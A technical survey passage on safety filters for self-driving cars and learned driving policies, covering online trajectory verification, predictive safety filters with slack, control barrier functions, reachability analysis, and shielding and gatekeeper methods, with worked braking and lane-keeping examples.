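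Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, check each planned trajectory while the car is driving, because no test programme could cover every traffic situation in advance. The check allows for measurement errors and for disturbances to the car itself. In outline, such a system works as follows:

1. An ordinary motion planner proposes a trajectory.
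2. The checker computes all positions that other road users could legally reach during each time interval.
3. It looks for a fail-safe trajectory that branches off from the proposed one and avoids all those positions.
4. If it finds one, the car may follow the proposed trajectory up to the branching point. Otherwise, it follows the fail-safe trajectory from the previous check.

Comparing positions only at separate instants in step 2 can miss a collision. Two 5 m cars driving towards each other, each at 27 m/s, get 10.8 m closer in 0.2 s, so they could pass through each other between two instants without overlapping at either. Brüdigam and colleagues avoid this by joining the regions of consecutive steps.

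Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting property legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. They tested it in critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that was unaware of other road users. This is a demanding test for a safety layer, since a learned policy is unlikely to do worse than a planner that ignores all traffic. Althoff said that in the simulations, the car came to a safe stop in emergencies and the safety layer did not impair its driving (Technical University of Munich [TUM], 2020).

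Later planners use the same test. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each component that proposes a behaviour, such as following a lane, must supply a planned trajectory and a fail-safe trajectory. A checker compares the fail-safe trajectory with the worst-case positions of other road users.

### Is a stopped car safe?

These guarantees treat stopping as safe partly by definition. Batkovic and colleagues count the collision constraint as satisfied once the car is in the safe set, so proving that the constraints hold does not rule out someone running into the car. They defend this choice by noting that people do not normally walk into stopped vehicles and that the road code does not hold a parked car responsible for a collision.

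This is reasonable at the side of a quiet street but much less so on a motorway. Suppose the car brakes at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s, and a car 20 m behind it starts braking equally hard 1 s later. The second car hits the first after about 3.8 s, at a relative speed of 6 m/s. Brüdigam and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that following cars keep a safe distance. Their fail-safe planner forecasts where a following car could go in the same lane and in adjacent lanes, but the same-lane forecast assumes that the following car will not hit the car in front.

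For motorways, Batkovic and colleagues suggest a different safe set, in which the car keeps a certain distance from the car ahead and matches its speed. At 30 m/s, a gap of 15 m is enough if both cars can brake equally hard and the rear one reacts within 0.5 s. But the equal-braking assumption does not cover crashes, and if the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the rear car needs 90 m.

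At junctions, the location of the stop matters. Under the general definition, an engineer can exclude unsuitable places, but the 2023 implementation accepts any full stop, even in the middle of a pedestrian crossing. Batkovic and colleagues acknowledge that stopping at crossroads and zebra crossings raises more complex questions, which they leave to future work.

Excluding the junction from the safe set would preserve the proof, because a car stopped outside the junction stays there. The car could then enter only with a plan that clears the junction. For a junction 12 m across and a car 5 m long, this takes 3.4 s at 5 m/s, plus 0.8 s to stop on the far side at 6 m/s². The plan fits within a 5 s horizon but not a 2 s one. If a queue blocks the exit, the car has to wait before entering the junction.

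### Worst-case and likely forecasts

The choice of forecast determines how fast the car can drive and whether the guarantee holds. Suppose a pedestrian stands on the pavement, 1.5 m from the side of the car's path, and could step out at 2 m/s, reaching the path in 0.75 s. Under a worst-case forecast, the car must always be able to stop before the pedestrian's position, get past it within 0.75 s, or come to a standstill within 0.75 s.

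A car 5 m long that keeps to its path and can brake at 6 m/s² can therefore pass at no more than 4.5 m/s (16 km/h). At higher speeds, there is a stretch of road where none of the three options is available. If stopping next to the pedestrian does not count as safe, for example because the car would block a crossing, the car cannot pass at any speed and has to wait until the pedestrian moves away.

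A forecast of the most likely behaviour assumes that the pedestrian stays on the pavement, so the car can pass at 15 m/s. As soon as the pedestrian steps out, the consistency condition fails and the guarantee no longer holds. Widening the forecast to cover 99% of pedestrians does not restore the guarantee. A car that passes 200 pedestrians an hour would still meet about two who leave the forecast region, although few of them would end up in front of the car.

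Brüdigam and colleagues combine the two forecasts, which lets the optimistic plan include an overtaking manoeuvre that worst-case planning would rule out. But the car still needs a worst-case backup at every step, so it is still limited to 4.5 m/s next to the pedestrian.

The car can drive faster only if the engineer excludes some behaviour from the worst case, usually on the basis of traffic rules. If the engineer assumes in the forecast that pedestrians cross only at crossings, the car may pass this one at 15 m/s. Between 18.75 m and 6.25 m before the pedestrian, it can neither stop in time nor get clear before someone stepping out reaches its path. The car covers this stretch in 0.83 s, and during that time safety depends on the pedestrian staying on the pavement or on the car having room to swerve.

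## When the optimisation fails or runs late

The proofs so far assume that the optimiser finds a plan whenever one exists, and does so before the car needs its next command. In a real car, the optimiser can fail to find a plan that exists, run out of time or start in a state from which no plan exists. In each case, the program still has to send a command to the steering and brakes.

### Finishing the last valid plan

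Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter has a fallback, for which it records when it last found a full-length plan. Suppose the horizon is 20 steps and the last success came at step 100. At step 101, the filter first looks for a new 20-step plan. If it finds none, it solves the same problem with a horizon of 19, which has a solution because 19 steps of the old plan remain. At step 102, it tries 20 steps again, then 18 if that fails. If every full-length attempt fails, the horizon reaches zero at step 120. By then the car is in the terminal set, and the terminal controller takes over. If the filter finds a full-length plan at any step, it counts from that step instead.

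The shorter problems keep the same objective, so the learned policy still has some influence during the fallback. The filter applies whichever input is closest to u_L while still allowing the car to reach the terminal set in the remaining steps.

This fallback makes up for a terminal set that is not invariant, and it also helps when the solver fails to find a plan that exists. If the solver is too slow, the second optimisation may also be late, so the program should also store the planned inputs and apply the next one when the deadline passes.

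Replaying stored inputs is a weaker fallback when the model has errors, because it doesn't correct the car's drift from the old plan. To show that the shorter problem has a solution, the proof for uncertain models uses a feedback rule that steers the car back towards that plan. The filter never has to compute this rule. In the earlier tube example, feedback keeps the error below 0.1 m, whereas 20 steps without feedback let it reach 0.4 m.

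Neither fallback covers a disturbance larger than the design assumed. Suppose the lane-keeping car must stay within 0.9 m of its path and a gust pushes it to 0.95 m. Every plan has to start from the measured state, which already breaks the limit, so no plan of any length can satisfy it. The optimiser therefore returns no plan, even though the car should steer back towards its path.

In a worse case, a disturbance can leave the braking car in a state where no fallback can prevent a collision. If the car is 18.75 m from the obstacle and travelling at 15 m/s when a bump from behind adds 0.5 m/s, it hits the obstacle at 3.9 m/s even under full braking.

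### What slack does to the guarantee

The usual remedy for the car at 0.95 m is a penalised slack variable s ≥ 0, which relaxes the lane limit to |e_y| ≤ 0.9 + s. Engineers normally soften only the limits on the state, because no penalty can change the physical limits of the steering and brakes.

If the penalty simply joins the filter's cost, its form matters. Suppose the learned policy requests an acceleration 4 m/s² above the highest safe value, and let s be the part of this excess that the filter lets through. With a quadratic penalty, the filter minimises

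```
(4 − s)² + w·s²,     which gives   s = 4 / (1 + w)
```

Even with a weight of w = 99, the filter exceeds the safe value by 0.04 m/s², although a safe input exists. A linear penalty w·s gives s = 0 once w is at least 8, but this threshold grows with how far the request exceeds the safe value. If a car's acceleration can range from −6 to +2 m/s², a request can be up to 8 m/s² too high, so w would have to be at least 16.

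With slack variables, the optimisation has a solution in every state, so recursive feasibility holds trivially and no longer implies safety. A program that logs only whether the solver succeeded will report success even when the car is outside its lane. The program also has to log the slack, because only a plan with zero slack is a valid backup plan.

Slack also suits lane boundaries better than collision constraints, because a car can return to its lane after crossing the line but cannot undo a collision. In the simulation by Batkovic and colleagues, softened collision constraints kept the optimiser returning plans even as the car hit the pedestrian.

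### Finding the smallest slack first

*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) avoids the trade-off between slack and the learned command by solving two problems in sequence. The first ignores the learned command and finds the smallest total slack for which a plan exists. The second is the ordinary filter, with the limits relaxed by that slack.

Allowing slack in the constraints ensures that the filter always has a solution, but not that the car gets back to safety. Suppose the car is inside its lane, but its best plan breaks the limit by 5 cm five steps from now. One step later, the rest of that plan still breaks the limit by 5 cm, now four steps ahead, so the total slack is unchanged. The optimiser may then pick a different plan with the same total slack that breaks the limit later, so the total is not guaranteed to fall.

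Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore change the first problem. With the state limits written as c(x) ≤ 0, it becomes

```
minimise    w_f·s_N + Σ_{i=0}^{N−1} ‖s_i‖

subject to  the model and the input limits
            c(x_i) ≤ −Δ_i + s_i,     s_i ≥ 0      for i = 0, …, N−1
            h_f(x_N) ≤ s_N,          s_N ≥ 0
```

The numbers Δ_i start at zero and grow with i, so the limits get stricter along the plan. Suppose they tighten by 1 cm per step and the car's predicted position five steps ahead is 0.92 m from the path. The limit there is 0.85 m, so the plan needs 7 cm of slack. If the car follows the plan, one step later the same position is only four steps ahead, where the limit is 0.86 m, and the slack needed falls to 6 cm.

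The function h_f is used for plans that cannot reach the terminal set within the horizon. It is at most zero inside the terminal set and positive outside, and at every state in a region around the set, some admissible input lowers it. These properties make it a control barrier function. If a plan ends outside the terminal set but within this region, one more step can bring its end closer to the set. The weight w_f must be large enough for this gain to outweigh any violation the extra step adds.

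The smallest value of this cost is the predictive control barrier function. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, if it starts below a certain level, it falls at every step until it reaches zero and then stays there. The car therefore converges to the states from which it needs no slack. The proof requires a continuous and exact model, bounded sets, a valid h_f, a large enough w_f and no further disturbances during the recovery. The theorem does not bound how long the recovery takes, and the only limit it gives on how far the car strays in the meantime is the one implied by the starting level.

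The barrier function's value can also serve as a training signal, because it measures how much constraint violation a command would lead to and not only how much the filter changed the command.

### Bringing a car back between its limits

Wabersich and Zeilinger's vehicle example is a simulated car with a target speed of 5 m/s. The car should stay within 2 m of a centre line and point at most 45 degrees away from it. The inputs are the acceleration and the rate at which the steering angle changes. The filter plans 2.5 s ahead in 50 steps of 0.05 s, and its limits tighten by 0.004 per step.

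The terminal set is small. The published matrix implies that a car pointing straight ahead at the target speed is in the set only within 0.19 m of the centre line, and that h_f is guaranteed to be reducible only out to about 0.7 m. With planning, the set of states that need no slack reaches the 2 m limit on both sides, except for headings that point away from the centre.

The recoverable region extends beyond the limits, and simulated cars starting from its extreme points all converged to the safe set. With w_f = 100,000, a plan's total slack may reach 13,000. This allowance is so large that recovery depends almost entirely on whether the car can get back near the centre line within 2.5 s.

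The model ignores tyre slip, so it is wrong in a skid, just when the car needs the recovery plan. The example is therefore more convincing for a car that starts in the wrong place than for one that has skidded there.

### Solvers that stop early

A solver can stop early if its current plan is feasible, but many fast solvers satisfy the constraints only as they converge, so an intermediate plan may violate them. The program can check the plan by simulating the model with the planned inputs and testing each limit and the terminal condition, which takes far less time than optimising. If the plan passes, the car can use it. Otherwise, the program applies the next stored input.

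Stopping the solver early is riskier in the first of the two slack problems than in the second, because the solver may return more slack than necessary, and the excess can let the filter pass an unsafe command. One safeguard is to compare the total slack with that of the shifted old plan and keep the plan and slack values with the lower total. In the design of Wabersich and Zeilinger, the slack problem depends only on the state, so a computer can solve it while the learned policy is still producing its command. Its solution also gives the second optimisation a feasible starting guess.

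Even a solver that meets its deadline delays the command. In the Volvo test, the optimisation took up to 40 ms of each 50 ms cycle, and a car at 15 m/s covers 0.6 m in that time. If the car in the braking example has exactly 18.75 m left and brakes 40 ms late, it hits the obstacle at 2.7 m/s. The filter can avoid this by predicting where the car will be when the command takes effect and planning from there.

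### Replacing the optimisation with a network

A neural network can do part of the online computation. In *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks*, Didier, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) train a network to predict the smallest total slack, using data generated by solving the slack problem offline for many states. The smallest total slack varies continuously with the state, which makes it easier to learn than the filter's output, which can jump when the state changes slightly.

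Online, the filter optimises over only one step. It chooses the input closest to the learned command among those that lower the network's value by a required amount. For the simulated car above, with two inputs and 50 steps, this leaves 2 unknowns instead of 100 planned inputs plus the slacks, and a longer horizon would not add any. Didier and colleagues report that computation time decreased significantly in a simulated driving example.

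The network's error weakens the guarantee. If its predicted value is never wrong by more than ε and falls by D in one step, the true value falls by at least D − 2ε. With ε = 0.01 and a required fall of 10% per step, the true value is sure to fall only while the predicted value is above 0.2. Below that, the car may stop approaching the safe set. This matches the theorem of Didier and colleagues, which guarantees convergence to a neighbourhood of the safe set if the approximation error is small enough.

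Some states in this neighbourhood can lie outside the lane limits, so an engineer would have to train the network with stricter limits than the real ones. The bound ε also has to hold throughout the region where the car operates. Low error on test states is evidence for such a bound but does not prove it.

The solver in the learned QP of Yin and colleagues runs a fixed number of iterations, such as ten. Each iteration multiplies by fixed matrices and sets negative values to zero, much like a neural network layer, so the computing time hardly varies. Training adjusts the constraints so that the commands are good after this number of iterations, even if the solver has not converged. The reward includes a bonus for every step survived and a penalty for ending an episode through a severe violation. Without these, the filter could learn to end episodes early to avoid further penalties, an incentive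 also present in Tatari's reward.

After training, Yin and colleagues can check the filter with another optimisation. It searches all states in a chosen set and all possible requests for the combination whose filtered command takes the car furthest out of the set. If the car stays inside even in this worst case, the set is invariant under the filter.

The certificate has several conditions that the fast version of the filter may not meet:

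- It applies to the exact solution of the QP, which may differ from the result after ten iterations. Running the solver to convergence would restore the certificate but give up the fixed computing time.
- It requires linear dynamics and uses their matrices, so an engineer needs a model to verify a filter that learned without one.
- It considers only states in which the learned QP has a solution. An engineer has to show separately that this is true throughout the set.
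- The search is not convex, so a local solver could miss the worst case.

### Between two samples

The filter checks its constraints only at the sampling instants, and a car can break a limit between two of them. If its lateral acceleration never exceeds a and the time step is T, it can stray beyond a straight line between two sampled positions by at most

```
a·T² / 8
```

For 2 m/s² and steps of 0.1 s, this is 2.5 mm. For steps of 0.5 s, which a planner might use to cover a long horizon with less computation, it is 6 cm. Tightening the planner's lane limit by this amount removes the problem.

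The discrete-time model can cause a larger error than the gap between samples. A model that holds the lateral velocity constant within each step, like the one in the earlier lane-keeping example, omits a·T²/2 of lateral movement per step, which is 1 cm for an acceleration a of 2 m/s² and a time step T of 0.1 s. This error adds up over the plan if the acceleration keeps the same sign.

For obstacles, the filter has to check the whole area that the car sweeps during each step, not just apply a slightly tighter limit. The two oncoming cars in the previous section needed the same check.

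### Rapid switching

A filter can also keep the car safe and still drive badly. Near the edge of the feasible set, its command depends steeply on the measured state. Take the braking car at 15 m/s with steps of 0.05 s, in which it covers about 0.75 m. If its stopping margin is m, it has to brake at about

```
6·(1 − m/0.75)  m/s²     for m between 0 and 0.75 m
```

A position error of 0.25 m therefore changes the required braking by 2 m/s². If the measured position jumps back and forth by 0.25 m, the brake command jumps with it. Longer steps of 0.1 s would reduce the change to 1 m/s², so running the filter more often makes this problem worse.

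Switching can be even more abrupt when the safe inputs do not form an interval. If the learned policy steers straight at an obstacle, the nearest safe input may be to the left at one step and to the right at the next. Each command has a valid backup plan, so the car does not hit the obstacle, but it may alternate between left and right until it has to brake. A small penalty for changing sides would reduce this without affecting the safety guarantee.

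### Safe but not stable

An ordinary filter lets the learned policy weave as long as a backup plan exists. If the policy always steers outward, the car can end up driving along the limit. In the simplified lane-keeping model, a car 0.9 m off its path with no lateral speed must not accelerate outward, so the filter reduces a requested +2 m/s² to 0. The car then stays at 0.9 m for as long as the policy repeats the request.

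Didier, Zanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive stability filters for nonlinear dynamical systems affected by disturbances*, warn that common safety filters can cause or encourage both kinds of behaviour. They also mention oscillations that drivers cause themselves by reacting late. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, address the same problem. Both groups keep the filter's constraints and its preference for the requested command, and add a limit on the tracking cost of the backup plan. In the version of Milios and colleagues, the extra constraint is

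```
Σ_{i=0}^{N−1} ℓ(x(i|k), u(i|k)) + V_f(x(N|k))  ≤  J_B(k)

J_B(k+1) = V(k) − ζ·ℓ(x_k, u_k)
```

V(k) is the cost of the filter's chosen plan at time k. With a standard terminal cost, the shifted plan costs at most V(k) − ℓ(x_k, u_k), as in the earlier stability proof. It therefore meets the new limit for any ζ up to 1, and the filter remains recursively feasible. The factor ζ sets how quickly the limit must fall, with ζ = 1 requiring the full decrease ℓ(x_k, u_k) and ζ = 0.1 requiring a tenth of it.

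Adding up all the steps shows that the total tracking cost of the drive is at most V(0)/ζ_min, where V(0) is the cost of the first plan and ζ_min is the smallest permitted ζ. With ζ_min = 0.1, the total is at most ten times V(0).

The constraint guarantees that the car converges to its target, but the car may first reach the target and leave again. If the car crosses the centre line with a plan whose cost is still 4, the limit on the plan's cost stays near 4, so the policy can steer away. Milios and colleagues call this weaker property bounded convergence. For uniform asymptotic stability, the limit must also shrink to zero as the car approaches the target, whatever happened before. They achieve this by ensuring that, near the target, the limit is no higher than the cost of a plan that follows the terminal controller.

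In a test of the weaker version, a simulated driver made two lane changes at about 10 m/s. The filter planned 30 steps of 0.02 s and could set ζ itself, down to 0.1. For the first five seconds, it let the driver's commands through, including some very harsh steering at 4.6 s. After that, the driver's inputs would have made the car unstable, and the filter intervened to keep it converging to the reference path. The harsh steering passed because the constraint limits an accumulated cost, not the sharpness of a single command, so a limit on comfort would need a separate constraint.

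Didier and colleagues account for disturbances in their proof, which shows that the car converges to a region around the target whose size depends on the disturbances. Their theorem holds for any feasible plan, so it still applies when the solver stops early with a feasible plan. They simulated a miniature car on a straight road at about 1.1 m/s, with tyre forces reduced to 30% to represent a slippery surface. The car had to stay within 0.1 m of its path while a poor controller requested the commands.

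The ordinary safety filter kept the car within the limits. With the stability constraint at full strength, the car also converged to the path. When Didier and colleagues required only 1% of the usual decrease in cost, the filter intervened less and the car converged more slowly. In the test with nonlinear tyres, the guarantee was only approximate, because the assumed disturbances roughly covered the linearisation error, and only within a limited range of states.

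Unlike an ordinary safety filter, a stability filter needs a reference path. For a moving reference, Milios and colleagues require a path that the car can follow exactly within its limits, and a lane's centre line often does not meet this requirement. The reference also has to reflect what the car should do. If the learned policy swerves around a pothole that the path planner missed, the filter may steer the car back towards the pothole.

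## Filters based on barrier functions, reachability and simulated backups

A predictive safety filter has to find a new backup plan at every time step. Engineers can avoid this search by describing the safe states in advance, so the filter checks only one step ahead. They can also use a fixed backup manoeuvre and simulate it instead of optimising it.

The filters can be compared on the braking car from the earlier example. The car is 22 m from the obstacle at 15 m/s, can brake at up to 6 m/s² and acts every 0.1 s, and its learned policy keeps requesting +2 m/s². The predictive filter passed the first request, changed the second to −1.10 m/s² and then braked fully.

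### One step with a barrier function

A control barrier function h is non-negative on a set of safe states and negative outside it. Schoellig and colleagues give a discrete-time condition for filtering with such a function. In its simplest form, it reads

```
h(f(x_k, u_k)) − h(x_k) ≥ −γ·h(x_k),     0 < γ ≤ 1
```

So h can decrease by at most a fraction γ of its value per step and never becomes negative. The filter applies the input closest to u_L that satisfies this condition and the input limits. It has no horizon or terminal constraint.

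For the braking car, h can be the stopping margin, d − v²/(2a). Braking at a rate b while covering a distance s reduces it by (1 − b/a)·s, so the condition becomes

```
b ≥ a·(1 − γ·h/s)
```

With γ = 1, the car only has to be able to stop after the step, and the filter gives the same commands as the predictive filter. With γ = 0.1, the initial margin of 3.25 m may shrink by only 0.325 m, so the filter immediately brakes at 4.7 m/s², rising to about 5.5 m/s² but never reaching 6 m/s². This is smoother, but the filter rejects a safe first request. On a longer approach at 15 m/s, it would start overriding the policy at a gap of 39 m.

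In continuous time, the condition limits how fast h can fall. If the input enters the dynamics linearly, the condition is linear in the input and the filter is a small QP. In discrete time, the braking condition is quadratic in the input but still convex.

The hard part is finding h. Suppose an engineer uses the gap, h = d, with γ = 0.1. The car may then cover at most a tenth of the gap per step, so it can hold 15 m/s until the gap is 15 m. One step later the gap is 13.5 m and the car may cover only 1.35 m, but even under full braking it covers 1.47 m. The filter then has no solution, and the car can no longer stop in time.

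For a barrier function to be valid, every state where h ≥ 0 must have an admissible input that meets the barrier condition. The set of those states is then control invariant, so the engineer has to find an invariant set, as with a terminal set. This is harder for a one-step filter because it keeps the car inside the set it is given, whereas a predictive filter can extend a small terminal set by planning. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's vehicle example, a one-step filter built on the terminal set alone would have confined the car to a narrow strip around the centre line.

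### Computing the safe set by reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes a suitable function from the model. Let ℓ(x) be the margin to the nearest constraint, such as the gap to an obstacle or the distance to the lane edge. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin the car will have from now on if it acts as well as possible:

```
V(x) = max over inputs of ( min over future times of ℓ(x_t) )
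```

The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set. For the braking car, the best action is full braking and the margin is smallest when the car stops, so V = d − v²/(2a). The calculation therefore gives the barrier function of the previous example without the designer having to derive it from stopping distances.

It works backwards from the end of a horizon of K steps, and can include a disturbance w that always acts in the worst way:

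```
V_K(x) = ℓ(x)
V_k(x) = min{ ℓ(x),  max_u min_w V_{k+1}(f(x, u, w)) }
```

Without disturbances, each pass removes the same states as the iteration for control invariant sets described earlier. Stopping too soon is also unsafe here, because V then excludes violations that occur just after the horizon.

The main obstacle to computing V is the number of state variables. On a grid with 100 values per variable, the two-state braking car needs 10,000 entries and a five-state vehicle model needs 10 billion. An eight-state model needs 10¹⁶, or about 40 petabytes at four bytes each. Once V has been computed, using it in the filter takes no more computation than using a barrier function.

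Neural networks can approximate V without a grid, but the safety argument must then account for distribution shift again, because an error in a rarely sampled state can make the filter approve an unsafe command.

### A value function trained on near misses

Random training states seldom lie on the boundary between safe and unsafe, where accuracy matters most. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) generate boundary states deliberately in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*. Pontryagin's principle gives conditions that optimal trajectories must satisfy. For a car that only just stays on the track, these conditions imply that it stops moving towards the edge at the moment it touches the edge. The method finds states where this happens and integrates the equations backwards in time to get the trajectories leading to them.

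Dallas and colleagues used an eight-state car model on an oval track with 12 m bends and edges 3 m from the centre line. They compared networks trained on these trajectories with networks trained on uniform boundary samples, using four random seeds per configuration. After 30,000 epochs, training on the trajectories reduced the failure rate from 0.66 to 0.30 for two-layer networks, but only from 0.50 to 0.45 for three-layer networks. With longer training, the difference narrowed and the failure rate reached 0.08.

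They also measured how well each learned safe set overlapped with a reference set, where 1 means a perfect match. For two-layer networks at 50,000 epochs, the overlap was 0.73 with the new samples and 0.46 with uniform ones. The exact safe set is intractable for this model, so the reference was a better approximation from a larger network with more training.

The network represents a control barrier value function, which combines the two approaches. This function multiplies the margin at future time t by e^{γt}. The factor does not change the margin's sign, so the safe set stays the same, but it lets the value V fall while the car is far from the boundary. A filter that never allowed V to fall would let the car approach the obstacle only under full braking.

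In the vehicle test, a human driver tried to race a full-size electric car around the oval. The filter changed the driver's steering by up to 0.6 rad and cut the torque by more than 1,200 N·m before bends, where the car slowed from 13.5 to 9.7 m/s. The car stayed on the track, and the filter took about 3 ms for each decision. In a simulation of one bend with the driver's uncorrected commands, the car left the track. This suggests that the filter prevented a departure but doesn't prove it, because the driver might have reacted differently without the filter.

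### A safe set that depends on track and grip

A value function computed for dry asphalt gives the wrong safe set on a wet road. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) add the shape of the next 254 m of track, the friction coefficient and the size of the disturbances to the network's inputs. One network can then represent the safe sets for many tracks and surfaces, over a 12 s horizon and for friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0.

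Their filter tests 129 candidate inputs at once and applies the one closest to the requested input among those that satisfy a barrier condition on V. If none does, a recovery policy learned together with V takes over.

In the main simulation, Sahin and colleagues trained the network on 27 racing circuits and tested it on 11 other tracks, using a controller deliberately tuned to drive too fast. The car left the track in every trial without the filter and in none with it. Its average speed with the filter was 13.07 m/s, compared with 13.16 m/s when a separate network was trained for each test track, so generalising to new tracks reduced speed by less than 1%.

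The results depended much more on the friction value given to the filter. When this value was correct, or wrong by about 0.1, there were no violations. With a true friction of 0.92, an error of 0.2 led to violations in 40% of trials if the assumed value was too low and 43% if it was too high. An error of 0.3 in either direction raised this to about 90%. On a more slippery surface with a friction of 0.72, overestimating by 0.2 led to violations in 73% of trials, compared with 17% for underestimating by the same amount.

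Underestimating grip can be dangerous in a bend, because the car turns more sharply for a given steering angle than the filter predicts. A pessimistic friction value is therefore not always safe, even though extra grip only helps a braking car. Each combination of true and assumed friction had 30 trials, and 30 trials without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

On a dry test area, a professional driver tried to force a full-size car out of its corridor. The filter changed 84% of the driver's commands while the car was moving, and near the boundary it often steered against the driver. The car's centre of gravity stayed within the corridor in every session, with accelerations close to 1 g. This criterion ignores the car's width, so a wheel could cross the edge without counting as a violation.

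The team also gave the filter friction values from 0.80 to 1.00 on a surface with an identified friction of 0.92, and the car again stayed inside. These friction errors were smaller than those that caused violations in simulation. Sahin and colleagues call the learned safe set uncertified, and they did not test the car on a slippery surface. The filter also does not estimate friction, so it does not solve the earlier problem of knowing the grip ahead.

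### Simulating a fixed backup

Model predictive shielding needs neither a large precomputed set nor an optimisation. In the version that Bastani (2019) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, the filter works as follows:

1. Simulate one step with the learned command.
2. From the resulting state, simulate a fixed backup policy for up to N steps.
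3. If the simulated car reaches a known invariant set without breaking a constraint, apply the learned command. Otherwise, apply the backup policy's command.

A state is recoverable if the simulation from it succeeds. If the car starts in the invariant set, its state remains recoverable at every time step. Step 3 ensures that an accepted command leads to a recoverable state, and after a rejection the car follows a backup that already succeeded in simulation from its current state. The proof assumes an exact model without random disturbances. If the computer runs out of time, it can reject the learned command.

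The backup policy can be hard braking or, as Bastani suggests, a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A poor backup makes the filter intervene more often but does not make it unsafe, because the filter relies only on simulations that succeed.

For the braking car, the backup is full braking. The first request passes because the simulated car stops 1.24 m short of the obstacle. The second fails, and the shield brakes at 6 m/s², although braking at 1.10 m/s² would have been enough. Full braking continues until the speed drops to 8.6 m/s. Another request for +2 m/s² then passes for a single step before full braking resumes. The car is safe but jerks, because the shield can only apply either the requested acceleration or full braking.

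A shield with a fixed backup maneuver also ignores other ways to avoid a collision. If the car could avoid the obstacle by moving 1.9 m sideways, doing so at a lateral acceleration of 6 m/s² would take 0.8 s, or 12 m of road at 15 m/s. A predictive filter that can plan this swerve could let the car get closer to the obstacle than the 18.75 m it needs to stop, but a shield that only simulates braking could not.

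### Choosing when to switch

The gatekeeper method also simulates the learned policy followed by the backup, but it tries several switching times and chooses the latest that works. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) proves that checking such a trajectory until it reaches the invariant set is enough to guarantee safety for all time. If no new trajectory passes, the vehicle keeps following the last one that did. The method searches only over the switching time. In a formation-flight problem, it found near-optimal solutions in 1% of the time a general trajectory optimiser needed.

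*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that shielding is the special case of gatekeeper that tries only one switching time, the next update. If both use the same backup and model, gatekeeper therefore accepts every command that the shield accepts. It may also accept commands that the shield rejects, because a backup that is blocked now may be available later.

In a motorway simulation, the car's lane is clear and its backup is to move to an empty lane further over, but a moving vehicle occupies the lane between. Gatekeeper computes that the car can keep going and change lanes later, so it left the driving controller in charge 100% of the time. The shield did so only 67.5% of the time because it changed lanes unnecessarily. A filter that turns the simulated backup into a barrier function left the controller in charge 60.8% of the time. These figures are averages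 over only five trials with the same arrangement of traffic.

The extra freedom depends on a longer forecast. While the backup is blocked, the car has to continue before it can switch to it. If the clear lane ahead becomes blocked during that time, the car may have no safe option. Gatekeeper also has to predict the learned policy's future commands, whereas shielding needs only the current one. This is difficult for a policy that steers from camera images, because the simulation would have to predict the images too.

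### Gatekeeper with uncertain noise

*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) points out that it is in general impossible to guarantee safety under random disturbances. A filter can instead limit the probability of failure, but the engineer may not know the true distribution of the disturbances.

Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, address this with a version of gatekeeper. They assume the true distribution can be obtained from an estimated one by moving each noise sequence by at most a distance β. If the safety margin changes by at most L per unit of noise, this shift can reduce the margin by at most L·β. The filter therefore simulates many noise sequences from the estimated distribution and counts a run as a failure if its margin is L·β or less. It accepts a switching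 time only if a statistical upper bound on the failure probability is low enough.

They tested the method in simulation, using a seven-state model of a Dallara F317 racing car on the Barcelona-Catalunya circuit. For each of ten switching times, the filter ran 1,000 simulations and allowed a failure probability of 10%. If the backup were certain to work once the car reached its invariant set, a switching time could have at most about 78 failures and still pass. With L = 2 and β = 0.25, each successful run also had to keep a margin of more than 0.5 m.

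The noise came from the differences between the car model and recorded laps in a driving simulator. The table gives the results of 50 half-lap attempts for each method. The driving controller was a sampling-based MPC, not a learned policy, but the filter treats both the same way.

| | Controller alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Half laps completed safely | 76% | 92% |
| Average speed | 52.5 m/s | 51.6 m/s |
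| Computing time per step | 6.3 ms | 21.0 ms |
| Time under the backup policy | none | 2.3% |

Failures fell from 12 to 4 in 50 attempts, with little loss of speed. With simpler Gaussian noise with a known distribution, they fell only from 4 to 3, which could easily be due to chance.

These results do not confirm the full theorem, which assumes a verified backup. Cherenson and colleagues designed the racing car's backup by hand, as a controller that follows the centre line at 6 m/s. Slowing from 52 to 6 m/s takes about 2.6 s even at the model's maximum braking, but each simulation covers only 0.5 s. Without a verified backup, the guarantee applies only to that half second. It also applies to each decision separately, and half a lap involves about 900 decisions, so the risk can accumulate.

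A simpler simulated vehicle, with a computed invariant set that holds with high probability, provided a fairer test of the theorem. Over 100 trials per setting, the chosen switching time met the required failure limit at least 94% of the time, above the guaranteed 90%.

### Where each filter gets its guarantee

| Filter | Work offline | Work online | Needed in advance | Premise that carries the guarantee |
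|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive filter | a small terminal set | optimisation over N steps | model, constraints, terminal set | the terminal set is invariant |
| Barrier function | a function h for the whole operating region | optimisation over one step | model, h | wherever h ≥ 0, an admissible input meets the condition |
| Reachability | V for the whole state space | look-up or one-step optimisation | model, constraints, disturbance bounds | V is never too high and its horizon is long enough |
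| Shielding | a backup policy and a small invariant set | one simulation | model, backup policy, invariant set | the backup keeps the car in the invariant set |
| Gatekeeper | as for shielding | one simulation per switching time | as for shielding, plus the policy's future commands | as for shielding, and the forecast holds until the switch |

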